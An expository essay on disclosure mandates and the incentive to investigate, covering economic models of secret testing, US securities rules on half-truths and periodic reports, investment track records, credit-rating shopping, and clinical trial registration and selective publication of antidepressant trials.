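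Before any tests, each product has an 80% chance of being safe, so the regulator leaves them all on the market. After an inconclusive result, that chance falls to 32 in 48, or 67%. The regulator would then withdraw the product, while the company would want to keep selling it.

If the regulator sees every test, a company that tests would expect to lose 48 products with inconclusive results, two thirds of them safe, so it prefers not to test and all 20 unsafe products stay on the market. If the company can test in secret, it tests all 100 products, reports the four it has proved unsafe and says nothing about the rest. The regulator understands what the company is doing and works out that 80 of the remaining 96 products (83%) are safe, so it lets them stay on the market. Secret testing therefore removes four unsafe products and no safe ones, and both the company and the regulator are better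 off than when the regulator sees every test.

The answer changes if the company is nearly as cautious as the regulator. Suppose it would withdraw a product whose chance of being safe is below 65%. It still wants to keep the products with inconclusive results, but it cares enough about removing unsafe ones to test even when the regulator will see the results. Open testing then removes all 20 unsafe products along with 32 safe ones, which the regulator considers worthwhile. Secret testing would leave 16 of the unsafe products on the market.

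The company and the regulator therefore both gain only if the company is much less cautious than the regulator but still cares about safety. A company that did not care at all would have no reason to report the four dangerous products. In Herresthal's main model, the regulator must also be inclined, before any tests, to keep the product.

A regulator can do better with a small chance of seeing the company's results than by always or never seeing them. Herresthal calculates the probability that is best for the regulator. In the example with the 30% company, this probability could rise to about 7% before the company stopped testing. The more the regulator and the company disagree, the lower it has to be.

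### What counts as proof

How much the sender investigates also depends on what they can prove. *Covert learning and disclosure* (Escudé 2026) models a sender who chooses any test in secret and at no cost, but can prove only certain things about the outcome.

His example concerns a claim that has a 25% chance of being true. The sender gains nothing if the receiver's belief is below 40%, 1 if it is between 40% and 80%, and 3 if it is 80% or above. Suppose the sender can prove only that the chance is at least 50%. If the receiver took this proof to mean 80%, the sender could secretly switch from a test that raises the belief to 80%, which succeeds 31% of the time (0.31 × 80% is about 25%), to one that raises it only to 50%, which succeeds half the time. The receiver anticipates the switch and assumes the minimum of 50%, so the sender gains 0.5 on average.

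If the sender could also prove that the claim has at least a 90% chance of being true, it would choose a test that raises the chance to 90% when it succeeds. This test succeeds only 28% of the time but earns the sender 3 when it does, an average of 0.83. Escudé shows that the receiver does best if the sender can prove only that the claim is certainly true. The sender then runs a perfect test, and the receiver learns whether the claim is true.

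As long as the sender can prove something good enough to be worth showing, the receiver learns whatever the sender has found. A mandate would then reveal nothing more, but a stricter standard of proof can produce better investigations. *Test Design* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) makes a similar recommendation for markets where sellers choose their own tests. Simple pass/fail certificates are likely to dominate these markets, and a social planner could improve the information and reduce spending on tests by raising the standard for a pass.

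### Deadlines and dates

Many mandates require disclosure on fixed dates. *Dynamic Information Acquisition and Optimal Disclosure Frequency* (Lee and Marinovic, 2023) models a manager who wants a high share price and can pay to learn about the firm sooner. As time passes without news, investors increasingly suspect that the manager is hiding something, and the price falls. Once it has fallen far enough, the manager starts investigating in the hope of finding good news to publish. If the manager must reveal everything on a set date, the manager stops investigating shortly beforehand, because there is too little time left to benefit from good news and no way to keep bad news quiet.

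Managers invest more in the quality of the firm if they expect to be able to show the results. Lee and Marinovic find that less frequent mandatory reports are better if the regulator's priority is efficient investment, and more frequent ones are better if its priority is to reduce spending on information.

*Exposure to the unexpected*, a discussion paper from Northwestern University's Kellogg School, considers a party to a contract who may learn something relevant before or after signing. A duty to disclose makes this party less keen to gather useful information. It can also discourage the party from sharing something learned after signing, because nobody can prove that the party did not already know it. A reliable time-stamp would solve this problem of proof, but it would not restore the incentive to gather information.

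### What a regulator would need to know

A disclosure mandate leaves receivers better informed if the sender would have investigated anyway, whether because tests cost little relative to their value, because the law already requires them, or because running the business produces the results. It leaves them less informed if the sender investigates mainly because it can hide bad results or because silence would look suspicious.

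Naive receivers can be better off with less information. Suppose all buyers in the opening example take silence to mean average quality. Without a mandate, a seller whose testing cost c is below 0.25 tests the products, charges 1 for the good ones and sells the bad ones for 0.5. Buyers learn which products are good but lose 0.25 on average, because half the time they pay 0.5 for something worthless. With a mandate, the seller stops testing, so buyers learn nothing but break even on average.

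Dahm, González and Porteiro (2009), in *Trials, Tricks and Transparency*, compare policies for drug companies deciding whether to run trials on products already on the market. They find that a voluntary results database without a compulsory registry is best if doctors can predict which companies will run trials. Doctors then take a missing entry as a sign of a failed trial, so companies post inconclusive results as well as good ones, and skipping a trial puts a company at a disadvantage. If doctors can't make these predictions, the choice is between no regulation, which produces more trials, and a compulsory registry with a database, which gives a fuller account of fewer trials. They give qualified support to the second option because it yields information about drugs that society knows less about.

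A regulator can observe some of these conditions. It can estimate the cost of a trial or an audit, and the liability rules are public. Laboratory experiments can give some idea of how receivers interpret silence. Herresthal's result also depends on how cautious the company is, which is much harder to find out because the company has a reason to exaggerate. A mandate would no longer discourage testing if the regulator could also dictate which tests to run, but Polinsky and Shavell doubt that regulators know enough to do this well.

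It is also hard to tell whether a mandate has discouraged investigation. Companies that publish few bad results may have better products, may be illegally withholding results, or may have stopped looking for problems. Counting investigations as they begin would help to distinguish these explanations, but would show a decline only if someone had also counted them before the mandate, when companies had no duty to disclose unpublished tests.

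## Securities law: half-truths, periodic reports and complete track records

Companies that sell shares to the public must obey both kinds of law that Grossman distinguished, a ban on deception and a duty to make particular statements. In the United States, the Securities Act of 1933 covers what a company must tell investors when it offers securities for sale, and the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 covers what it must tell them while those securities trade. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) writes the detailed rules under both. Investment managers, who advertise their past returns, face further rules about counting the accounts that did badly along with those that did well.

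### Half-truths and silence

SEC Rule 10b-5(b) forbids false statements of material fact in connection with buying or selling securities. It also forbids leaving out a material fact if the omission makes what the speaker did say misleading. Lawyers call such a misleading statement a half-truth. Even a sincere opinion can be a half-truth if the speaker hides facts about its basis.

Suppose a company tests a new product five times and announces the one positive result. The announcement is true but probably a half-truth, because investors will assume it reflects all five tests. If the company says nothing about its tests, it has made no statement that the failures could make misleading.

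In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), the Supreme Court confirmed that the rule does not cover silence of this kind. A Macquarie subsidiary stored No. 6 fuel oil, which typically contains close to 3% sulphur. In 2016 a United Nations agency capped the sulphur content of shipping fuel at 0.5% from 2020, and Macquarie did not discuss the cap in its public offering documents. In February 2018 Macquarie announced that customers had contracted for less storage, partly because the market for this oil had declined, and its share price fell 41%.

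Moab Partners, an investor, sued, relying on Item 303, an SEC rule that requires companies to report known trends or uncertainties reasonably likely to have a material effect on their sales or income. Among federal appeals courts, the Second Circuit had accepted such claims and the Third, Ninth and Eleventh had not, according to Katten's *Supreme Court Rejects Pure Omissions Liability Under Rule 10b-5*.

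The Supreme Court unanimously sided with the majority of circuits. Rule 10b-5(b) refers to "statements made", so a court must identify a statement before deciding whether an omission made it misleading. Section 11(a) of the 1933 Act, by contrast, expressly makes companies liable if a registration statement, the document they file before offering securities, omits a fact "required to be stated therein". Justice Sotomayor compared a pure omission to a child not telling his parents he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to telling them he had dessert.

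Moab and the federal government had argued that reasonable investors know about Item 303, and so take silence to mean that a company has no bad trends to report. Sophisticated receivers do read silence this way when disclosure is mandatory, so a sender who secretly breaks the mandate gains more from silence than it would without one. The Court replied that Moab and the government had ignored the words "statements made" and that their reading would turn a rule against fraud into a rule about disclosure.

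Macquarie still had to comply with Item 303, but the decision limits who can enforce that duty. The SEC can prosecute a violation, while private investors can sue only if the omission turns a statement into a half-truth or, for registration statements, under Section 11. The Court left open whether other parts of Rule 10b-5 cover pure omissions.

Under the half-truth rule, a company with one positive and four negative tests can no longer show the positive result alone. Showing all five would lower investors' belief in the product to 0.015, so the company says nothing. A company whose only test was positive can announce the result, and investors who trust the rule can hold a belief of 0.80 in the product instead of discounting it to 0.60. The rule therefore makes reports more credible but gives companies a reason to report less often.

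Investors also have to find out about the four failures. A 1995 federal law generally prevents them from demanding a company's documents until their complaint survives a motion to dismiss, so they need evidence of the hidden tests from another source.

### Adverse results that are not statistically significant

A company may admit that it left out a bad result but argue that the result was too weak to matter. The Supreme Court considered this defence in *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011). About 70% of Matrixx's sales came from Zicam, a cold remedy. Doctors and researchers had told the company about patients who lost their sense of smell after using it. The company kept forecasting strong growth and publicly called reports of a link unfounded. When investors sued, Matrixx argued that the reports could not be material because they were too few to be statistically significant.

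The Court unanimously refused to adopt that threshold. An omitted fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would think it significantly altered the total mix of information available. Doctors and drug regulators often act on evidence that falls short of statistical significance, so a reasonable investor might too. But the Court did not require companies to disclose every complaint about a product. The existence of adverse reports is not enough by itself, and courts have to look at the reports' source, content and context.

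A significance threshold would have been easy to exploit. Suppose a company runs three independent studies of a side effect, each with a one-sided p-value of 0.10. None is significant at the usual 0.05 level, so the company could treat each as immaterial. Combined with equal weight, they give a p-value of about 0.013. A company could even deliberately run several small studies instead of one large study that would have detected the harm.

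*Matrixx* does not help investors if a company has said nothing about the subject. The Court noted that companies can control what they must disclose under the rule by controlling what they say to the market.

### Reports on a fixed schedule

Scheduled reports are harder to avoid because a company must file them even when it has nothing it wants to say. The SEC's *Semiannual Reporting* (2026), which proposes relaxing the current schedule, traces these requirements back to annual reports in 1935. The SEC required some companies to report quarterly sales from 1946 to 1953. In 1955 it introduced half-yearly reports, which contained little more than the main lines of an income statement, and in 1970 it replaced them with the quarterly reports that companies still file.

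Public companies now file three quarterly reports a year on Form 10-Q and an annual report on Form 10-K, which covers the last quarter. A quarterly report contains full financial statements, which an independent accountant must review but need not audit. It also includes legal proceedings, material changes in risk factors and management's discussion of the results. A company must keep accounts and compile this information even if it would prefer not to know it, whereas sellers in the earlier models could escape a disclosure mandate by not testing.

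As National Law Review's *A Practical Fix for a Common MD&A SEC Comment?* explains, Item 303 requires management's discussion to give the reasons for material changes in a company's figures, including changes that offset one another. Without that requirement, a company that lost one large customer and gained another could report steady sales and mention neither. SEC staff often ask companies to say how much each factor contributed, but companies reply that they cannot always separate factors such as price and volume.

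The duty to report trends is narrower, because it covers only "known" trends and uncertainties. If a company has never studied whether its main product will survive a new regulation, it may know of the regulation but have no estimate to report. Scheduled disclosure therefore covers the accounts every company has to keep and whatever else the company has found out, but it doesn't usually make the company run a test it would rather avoid.

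In May 2026 the SEC proposed letting companies report every six months instead of every quarter. On 23 November, A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026) still described this as a proposal, and gave early 2027 as the expected date for final rules on some of the SEC's larger disclosure projects. Quarterly reporting therefore remains compulsory.

National Law Review's *SEC Proposes Semi-Annual Reporting for Public Companies* (2026) describes a proposal that would let companies choose between quarterly and half-yearly reports. A company would choose once a year by ticking a box and could not switch before the year ended. The new half-yearly report, Form 10-S, would have the same content as a quarterly one and would be due 40 or 45 days after the half-year, depending on the type of company.

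Suppose a large company's financial year ends in December and its sales collapse in July. With quarterly reports, investors would see the figures by about 9 November. With half-yearly reports, they might have to wait for the annual report, which the largest companies must file by about 1 March, unless the company had to report the collapse separately or chose to announce it.

A company must choose its reporting schedule in advance, so it cannot skip a report because the quarter was bad. But it could still voluntarily publish results for a good quarter and withhold them for the next. Investors would have good reason to be suspicious, since they know that a large company has quarterly figures.

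SEC chair Paul Atkins made a similar argument in an interview, saying "Let the market decide," according to Chief Investment Officer's *Atkins* (2026). The United Kingdom stopped requiring quarterly reports in 2014, but many British companies still publish them because investors want them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Proposed Rules Could Decrease Reporting Requirements For Public Companies* (2026). The same article reports that the SEC estimates the savings at more than $200 million a year and that there were over 5,000 public comments.

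The Council of Institutional Investors' *Comment Letter on the SEC's Proposal to Replace Quarterly Reporting* (2026) objects that fewer reports would give investors fewer observations from which to identify a company's trends. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) reports that a group of professors at the Wharton business school thinks the SEC overstates the proposal's benefits and understates its harms. In Lee and Marinovic's model, less frequent reports improved investment but also led managers to spend more on gathering information, which gives some support to each side.

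### Counting every account

An investment manager can run many accounts and advertise only the best one. Suppose five accounts of equal size follow the same strategy and return 12%, 7%, 5%, 2% and −6%. A manager who advertises the 12% return is telling the truth about one account, but the average return was 4%.

The Global Investment Performance Standards (GIPS), a voluntary code that the CFA Institute administers, deal with this by requiring firms to group accounts with a similar mandate, objective or strategy into composites. A firm must include every fee-paying discretionary account in at least one composite, and it must define membership by strategy, not by results. It cannot use poor performance as a reason to move an account to another composite. When a client leaves, the account's past returns stay in the record, so the firm cannot improve its history by closing accounts that did badly.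 Firms must show at least five years of results, or the whole life of a younger composite, and build up to ten years.

The SEC's 2020 marketing rule makes a similar principle compulsory for investment advisers. Advisers who advertise the returns of one portfolio must include the returns of all portfolios with substantially similar policies, objectives and strategies. They may leave some out only if the advertised result is not materially higher than it would have been with all of them. If they show only some of the investments within a portfolio, they must provide or offer the results of the whole portfolio. An earlier version of the rule required advisers who advertised their profitable stock recommendations to offer a list of every recommendation from the past year.

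These rules do what a half-truth rule does, but compliance is easier to check. An adviser must count the missing accounts whether or not they would have mattered to a reasonable investor, so a court doesn't have to decide that question. Advisers, like brokers, must also keep records that SEC examiners can inspect.

Mutual fund track records can mislead investors when they leave out the funds that failed. In *Mutual Fund Incubation*, Evans (2010) studied fund companies that start several funds privately, wait to see how they perform, and open only some of them to the public. He identified these incubated funds by the delay between when a fund started and when it received a ticker symbol. They beat other new funds by 3.5% during incubation, after adjusting for risk, and attracted more money when they opened, but their performance advantage then disappeared.

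Luck alone can produce a figure of that size. Suppose a company starts five funds whose managers have no skill, and each fund's return differs from the market's by a random amount with a standard deviation of three percentage points. The best of the five will beat the market by about 3.5 points on average, while the five together will on average match it. Investors who see only the best fund's record will expect an advantage that its manager does not have.

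Neither rule on composites fully covers this practice. The SEC's marketing rule does not apply to mutual fund advertisements, which have their own rules. GIPS lets firms leave out accounts that pay no fees, which could include a fund that holds only the firm's own money.

A manager who tries ten strategies and abandons nine can truthfully present a complete composite for the tenth without mentioning the others. GIPS partly addresses this by requiring firms to keep discontinued composites on a list for five years and to provide the list to prospective clients who ask. A client who sees the nine abandoned strategies can then give less weight to the tenth's record.

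The list omits strategies that the manager tried only on historical data. A manager with a computer can test thousands of these in an afternoon without opening an account. The SEC allows advisers to advertise such hypothetical results only to audiences for whom they are relevant, and requires advisers to provide information about the assumptions behind the results. It doesn't require them to publish every simulation they ran.

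### Shopping for a credit rating

A company that issues bonds can ask several agencies for a credit rating and publish only the most favourable. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) shows that published ratings can be biased as a result, even if every agency is honest and right on average. The bias depends on how much the agencies disagree. They tend to agree about a simple bond, so the issuer gains little by shopping around, but they disagree more about a complicated security, which gives the issuer a wider range of ratings to choose from.

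Suppose three agencies' ratings have independent errors that average zero. If the standard deviation of the errors is a tenth of a rating notch, the best of the three ratings will be too high by less than a tenth of a notch on average. If the standard deviation is a full notch, the best rating will be too high by about 0.85 notches on average, compared with 0.56 if there were only two agencies. More competition between agencies can therefore make published ratings less accurate.

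Skreta and Veldkamp assume that investors do not allow for this selection. *Opacity, Credit Rating Shopping, and Bias* (Sangiorgi and Spatt, 2017) considers investors who do, and so pay the right price on average. If investors know which ratings an issuer has obtained, the issuer has to publish them all, as in the unraveling argument. If they don't know, an issuer with a bad rating can pretend it never asked for that rating. Investors then learn less from ratings about which projects are worth financing, and some money goes to the wrong ones.

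Regulators have tried to make the hidden ratings visible. In 2008 the three largest agencies agreed with New York's attorney general to disclose the mortgage securities that issuers had submitted to them for initial review. The European Union's similar 2009 rule for structured products applies whether or not the issuer buys a final rating. These disclosures resemble registration, because they reveal that an agency reviewed a security but not necessarily what it concluded.

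In 2009 the SEC proposed going further by requiring issuers to disclose preliminary ratings from agencies they decided not to use, but it never adopted the proposal. The investors in Sangiorgi and Spatt's model might not need this disclosure, since they can infer that an unpublished rating was bad once they know it exists. The investors in Skreta and Veldkamp's model would need to see the rating itself, and seeing it would help only if they took it into account. An issuer could avoid either kind of disclosure by using an agency's published method to estimate its rating before contacting any agency.

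### Whether mandates have helped investors

Stigler (1964), in *Public Regulation of the Securities Markets*, compared industrial stocks issued in the 1920s with others issued between 1949 and 1955. He measured each group's returns against the market and found no significant difference between the two averages, which he took as evidence that the 1933 Act had done little for investors.

But a mandate could work well without raising average returns. Sophisticated investors in the 1920s would already have paid a fair price on average for shares in companies that hid information. A mandate would make individual prices more accurate, so later returns should vary less. Returns did vary much less in Stigler's later group, but they could also have done so because the law kept risky companies out of the market or because the 1950s were calmer. His comparison therefore cannot settle whether the mandate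 made prices more accurate.

Benston (1973), in *Required Disclosure and the Stock Market*, examined the 1934 Act by comparing companies on the New York Stock Exchange. About 62% of the companies he studied already published their sales, and the Act forced the rest to start. Benston found no measurable benefit to investors in the companies that had to change, and he took the amount of voluntary disclosure as a sign that the market was working.

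Suijs and Wielhouwer (2019), in *Disclosure policy choices under regulatory threat*, point to another explanation for the voluntary disclosure: companies hoped to avert regulation. In their model, firms often disclose just enough to make a new rule not worth its cost. Sometimes disclosure by one of two firms is enough, so each would rather leave it to the other. If companies disclosed before 1934 because of the threat of a mandate, their disclosures are poor evidence of what companies would do without that threat. The same caution applies to British companies that still report quarterly, since the government could reinstate the requirement it repealed.

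In *Mandatory Disclosure and the Protection of Investors*, Easterbrook and Fischel (1984) accept that companies have strong reasons to disclose voluntarily. They think a better argument for a mandate is that a company's disclosures also benefit people who do not pay for them, such as investors in its competitors. They treat the case for the existing laws as unproven.

Coffee (1984) makes a stronger case for mandates in *Market Failure and the Economic Case for a Mandatory Disclosure System*. One of his arguments concerns missing information. Schwartz (2020), in *Voluntary Disclosure for Primary Securities Offerings*, illustrates this problem with McDonald's, which sells enough soft drinks to know something about the value of Coca-Cola's shares but has no reason to collect and publish the figures. Coffee's other argument is that managers may hide their own excessive pay or poor work even if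 shareholders would benefit from knowing. The unraveling argument leaves out this conflict because it treats the company as a single sender that wants a high share price.

Both problems mainly affect shares that investors already trade with one another. When a company first sells shares, suspicious buyers pay less, and the company's owners bear the loss. Coffee acknowledged that the theory of voluntary disclosure has some validity here, and Schwartz argues that first sales may not need a mandate. Stigler looked for the benefits of mandatory disclosure in first sales, where Coffee's theory gives least reason to expect them. Schwartz's conclusion depends on buyers being suspicious when a company withholds information, and the laboratory evidence suggests that inexperienced buyers often are not.

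Better evidence comes from a 1964 law that extended the disclosure rules for listed companies to large companies whose shares traded over the counter, outside the exchanges. Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen (2006), in *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments*, compared the affected companies with similar listed companies that already had to comply. Between when the law was first proposed and when it took effect, the shares of the most affected companies gained between 11.5% and 22.1% relative to the comparison group. They also gained about 3.5% in the weeks around each company's announcement that it had begun to comply.

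These gains suggest that disclosure changed what managers did, since revealing hidden results would not by itself explain them. In the earlier models, a mandate leaves the average price unchanged if investors are sophisticated and lowers it if they are naive. Greenstone and colleagues think disclosure may have led managers to focus more on shareholders' interests, which fits Coffee's argument about managers. But some of shareholders' gains may have come at insiders' expense, and the larger estimate covers a long period in which other news could have affected prices.

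*Economic Consequences of SEC Disclosure Regulation* (Bushee and Leuz, 2005) studied much smaller companies. From 1999 the OTC Bulletin Board, an electronic quotation service, began removing companies that did not file reports with the SEC or another financial regulator. About three quarters of the companies that had not been filing left the service rather than start filing. The shares of those that complied became easier to trade, but these companies had chosen to stay, presumably because they expected the benefits to exceed the costs.

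Shares in companies that had already been filing also became permanently easier to trade, and their prices rose around the change, although the rule required nothing new of those companies. Bushee and Leuz take this as a sign that one company's disclosure can benefit others. This finding also weakens Benston's test, because if the 1934 Act helped companies that already published their sales, comparing other companies with them would understate the Act's effect.

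The companies that left the Bulletin Board moved to a less regulated market where investors could still buy their shares. If companies can avoid a disclosure mandate by changing markets, investors may know least about the companies with the most to hide, and about many honest ones too small to afford the reports.

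## Registering clinical trials and reporting their results

Clinical trial law requires reports on each trial, whereas securities law makes companies report on a fixed calendar. A trial's sponsor, usually a drug company, university or hospital, has to announce the trial around the time it starts and publish the results after it ends. The sponsor is the sender here, and the receivers include regulators, doctors and patients. In the United States, sponsors post both the announcement and the results on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry run by the National Institutes of Health (NIH).

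A sponsor can defeat the system by never registering a trial, by registering it and withholding the results, or by reporting a different outcome from the one it registered.

### One trial from enrolment to results

Suppose a company is running a phase 3 trial of a migraine drug at hospitals in Ohio and enrols its first patient on 1 March 2024. Phase 3 is the late stage that regulators mostly rely on when deciding whether to approve a drug. The federal rule in eCFR's *Clinical Trials Registration and Results Information Submission* (2016) requires the company to register the trial within 21 days of that enrolment, by 22 March.

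The entry describes the treatments, the number of patients the company plans to enrol and every primary and secondary outcome measure. The primary outcome is the most important one, such as the number of days with migraine in the third month of treatment. The company may change its entry later, but NIH keeps every earlier version public, so anyone can see if the company has replaced the third month with the second.

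The 21-day grace period means that a trial can be registered after data collection has begun. This hardly matters in a trial that follows patients for months without telling their doctors who got the drug, but in a short trial of an emergency treatment, the company could have seen some results before it declared which outcomes it was measuring.

If the company takes its last measurement of the primary outcome on 30 June 2025, it has a year to submit results for every primary and secondary outcome. The submission must also include the number of patients who dropped out, all deaths, all serious adverse events, and any other adverse event that affected more than 5% of a treatment group. NIH posts this information within 30 days of receiving it.

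The company must also submit the trial's protocol and statistical analysis plan, with any amendments that an ethics board approved. These become public only when the results do, and readers can then compare the analysis with the plan. The company must report the analyses in the plan, any it has already made public, and any on the primary outcome that the regulator requested. It does not have to mention any other analyses, however many it ran.

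Staff at NIH's National Library of Medicine then look for errors and inconsistencies, and the company has 25 days to correct any they find in the results. Staff can catch a table whose patient numbers do not add up, but they would probably miss a wrong figure that looks plausible. Passing this review is not a defence for a company that has broken the law.

A company seeking approval for a drug can delay posting its results by filing a certificate before the one-year deadline. The delay ends 30 days after the regulator approves the drug or two years after the certificate is filed, whichever comes first, so the migraine results might not appear until June 2028. If the company wants approval for a new use of an existing drug, it has to file a certificate for every trial of that use in the same application. It therefore cannot post the good results on time and delay only the bad ones, although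 it can still publish the good ones in a journal. The rule has no matching requirement for drugs awaiting their first approval.

If the company submits nothing, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can send a pre-notice warning and then a formal notice of noncompliance. It can also fine the company up to $10,000 for all the violations in a single proceeding, according to McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data*. If the company has not complied within 30 days of the notice, the FDA can add up to $10,000 a day. A company that did not comply for a year after a notice could owe more than $3 million. Sponsors can also lose federal grant funding.

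### Trials outside the rules

Many trials are not subject to these duties. The US rule exempts phase 1 drug trials, which are usually small early studies of safety and dosage, and small feasibility studies of medical devices. It also excludes trials of treatments that the FDA does not regulate, such as most surgical techniques and psychotherapy, and trials with no connection to the United States. Observational studies are excluded too, except for some studies of devices in children that the FDA orders after approval. *In a Long-Awaited Move, FDA Enforces Trial Result Transparency*, an Undark article reprinted by The Good Men Project, cites a 2021 estimate that the law covered slightly less than a quarter of all clinical trials.

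Trials of new devices must be registered, but NIH does not make the entries public until the FDA has approved or cleared the device, unless the sponsor agrees. An outsider therefore cannot know that the trial exists until the results arrive. The entry gives the regulator a dated record, but a doctor who does not know about the trial cannot treat its missing result as a bad one.

The European Union's Clinical Trials Regulation, which took effect in January 2022, covers more drug trials, including those in phase 1. A sponsor must apply for permission to start a trial through the same system that provides the public record, so it has no separate registration step to forget.

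| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 drug trials | Exempt | Covered |
| Medical devices | Same rule as drugs, with exemptions | Separate law |
| Registration | Within 21 days after first enrolment | Through the application, before the trial starts |
| Results due | One year after the last measurement of the primary outcome | One year after the end of the trial, or six months if the patients are children |
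| Summary for lay readers | Optional | Compulsory |
| Penalties | Federal fines and loss of grants | Each member state sets its own |

The EU also requires companies applying to sell a drug to publish the full clinical study report, which is much longer than the summary, within 30 days of the end of the approval process. But the Undark article describes a study, not yet peer-reviewed, by Till Bruckner, founder of the transparency campaign TranspariMED. He found that about half of the European trials he examined had not reported their results to the EU system on time.

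### From a lawsuit to a federal rule

ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, after a 1997 law called for a public registry of trials on serious and life-threatening diseases. Sponsors did not yet have to publish results there. In June 2004, New York's attorney general sued GlaxoSmithKline over its antidepressant paroxetine, alleging that the company had run at least five studies in children and adolescents but published only one. According to The Good Men Project, the unpublished results included evidence that the drug did not help adolescents and increased suicidal thoughts and behaviour.

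The state had to sue for fraud because no law at the time required the company to publish the other studies. The company settled that August for $2.5 million and agreed to put summaries of its trials online, but the settlement did not bind other companies.

A month later, the editors of a group of leading medical journals announced that they would no longer consider a trial for publication unless its sponsor had registered it. If a trial began enrolling in July 2005 or later, the sponsor had to register it before the first patient enrolled. Between May and October 2005, the number of trials on ClinicalTrials.gov rose from about 13,000 to nearly 23,000.

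The editors' rule relies on the fact that sponsors do not know in advance which trials will succeed. Suppose a company plans five trials and hopes to publish whichever go well. If it waits for the results and registers only the successes, it will be too late to publish them in these journals, so it has to register all five at the start. The rule does not affect a trial that the company never intends to publish, however good the results.

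ClinicalTrials.gov lets sponsors register a study even after completing it, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. Late registration improves the record but also lets a sponsor choose the outcomes after seeing the data, so readers have to compare the registration date with the date the trial began.

In 2007, Congress required sponsors to register most later-stage trials of drugs and devices. It also required them to report results, but at first only for products that the FDA had approved. A company whose drug failed could abandon it and publish nothing, although the results might have warned others testing similar drugs. The 2016 rule closed this gap for trials completed from 18 January 2017. Sponsors now have to report results even if the product never reaches the market, as National Law Review's *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement* (2026) explains.

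### What doctors could not see about antidepressants

Evidence on how much selective publication matters comes from drug trials submitted to the FDA. Companies seeking approval must give the agency the results of their trials, including the unsuccessful ones, and the analyses they planned. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) searched the medical journals for each of 74 trials in the FDA's reviews, which covered 12 antidepressants and 12,564 patients.

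| FDA's view of the trial | Published, in line with the FDA's view | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (38 trials) | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable (36 trials) | 3 | 11 | 22 |

Of the 51 published trials, 48 (94%) looked positive. Of all the trials, including unpublished ones, the FDA considered only 51% positive. The published trials also made the drugs look more effective. The average difference between drug and placebo was 0.41 standard deviations in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's data.

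The distortion varied by drug. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* reports that the FDA's figures were 10% lower than the published ones for fluoxetine and 41% lower for nefazodone. Companies had published every fluoxetine trial but only a third of the bupropion trials, so a doctor could not have corrected for it by discounting every drug's published figures equally.

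Of the 23 unpublished trials in the table, 22 were negative or questionable. A sophisticated reader who knew that these trials existed and inferred from the silence that they had all failed would have been wrong only once. But the journals gave readers no list of unpublished trials.

Such a list would not have exposed the 11 trials that companies published as if they were positive, using methods that appeared to depart from the plan the FDA had seen. If a law had forced companies to publish the 23 missing trials accurately but had left these 11 articles alone, 49 of the 74 trials, or 66%, would still have looked positive. If companies had instead corrected the 11 articles but kept the missing trials hidden, 37 of the 51 published trials, or 73%, would have looked positive. Reaching the true figure of 51% would have required both remedies.

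A follow-up study, *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022), found that reporting had improved. It examined 30 trials of four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA considered 15 of the trials positive, and companies had published all of those accurately. They had also accurately published 7 of the 15 negative trials, or 47%, compared with 11% in the older group by the study's updated count. The average effect was 0.29 in the journals and 0.24 in the FDA's data, so publication still exaggerated it by about a fifth, down from about a third.

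The improvement came after the paroxetine lawsuit, the journals' rule and the 2007 law, and it is hard to say which of them caused it. The newer group also contains only four drugs. Most of the negative trials of these drugs still went unpublished or appeared in a misleading form, which is a poor result for a field where the earlier scandal was well known.

### Fewer successes after 2000

If sponsors have to name the primary outcome in advance, fewer trials should succeed by chance. Suppose a drug does nothing and a trial measures ten independent outcomes, each with a 5% chance of looking significant. A sponsor who chooses the primary outcome afterwards has about a 40% chance of finding at least one significant result to report as a success, compared with 5% for a sponsor who named the outcome beforehand. Outcomes in real trials tend to be correlated, so the gap would be smaller.

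Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, studied 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by a single US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published later.

Twelve of the later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If their researchers had been free to call that measure the primary outcome, at least 48% of the later trials would have counted as successes, not far from the earlier figure. This is consistent with researchers having previously chosen outcomes after seeing the data, but it does not show that they did.

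Other changes around 2000, when registration began, may also have affected the results. Treatment for heart disease had improved, for instance, so a new drug had less room to make a difference. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out some explanations, because the share of trials that compared a drug with a placebo rather than another treatment had not changed, and industry sponsorship made no difference to the results. But they cannot separate the effect of registration from that of other changes over time, because the earlier trials finished before the registry existed.

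They also recorded whether researchers had registered a trial before publishing it, a weaker condition than registering it before enrolling anyone. Large heart trials often run for five years or more. Any whose results appeared soon after 2000 must have enrolled patients before ClinicalTrials.gov opened, so their outcomes could not have been registered there before enrollment began. The fall from 57% to 8% is too large to be chance, but registration probably explains only part of it.

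Decker and Ottaviani (2023), in *Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials*, looked at how results cluster around the threshold for significance, which avoids the comparison between periods. They took p-values that sponsors had reported to ClinicalTrials.gov for pre-approval drug trials and converted them into z-scores, which measure how far a result is from zero in standard errors. A z-score of 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% threshold.

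Without selective reporting, a z-score is about as likely to fall just above 1.96, the usual threshold for statistical significance, as just below it. If 200 trials have z-scores in a narrow band around the threshold, about 100 should be on each side. If 130 are above it and 70 below, someone has probably been adjusting analyses or withholding near misses. Decker and Ottaviani found an upward jump at the threshold only among trials whose sponsors had not registered them in advance.

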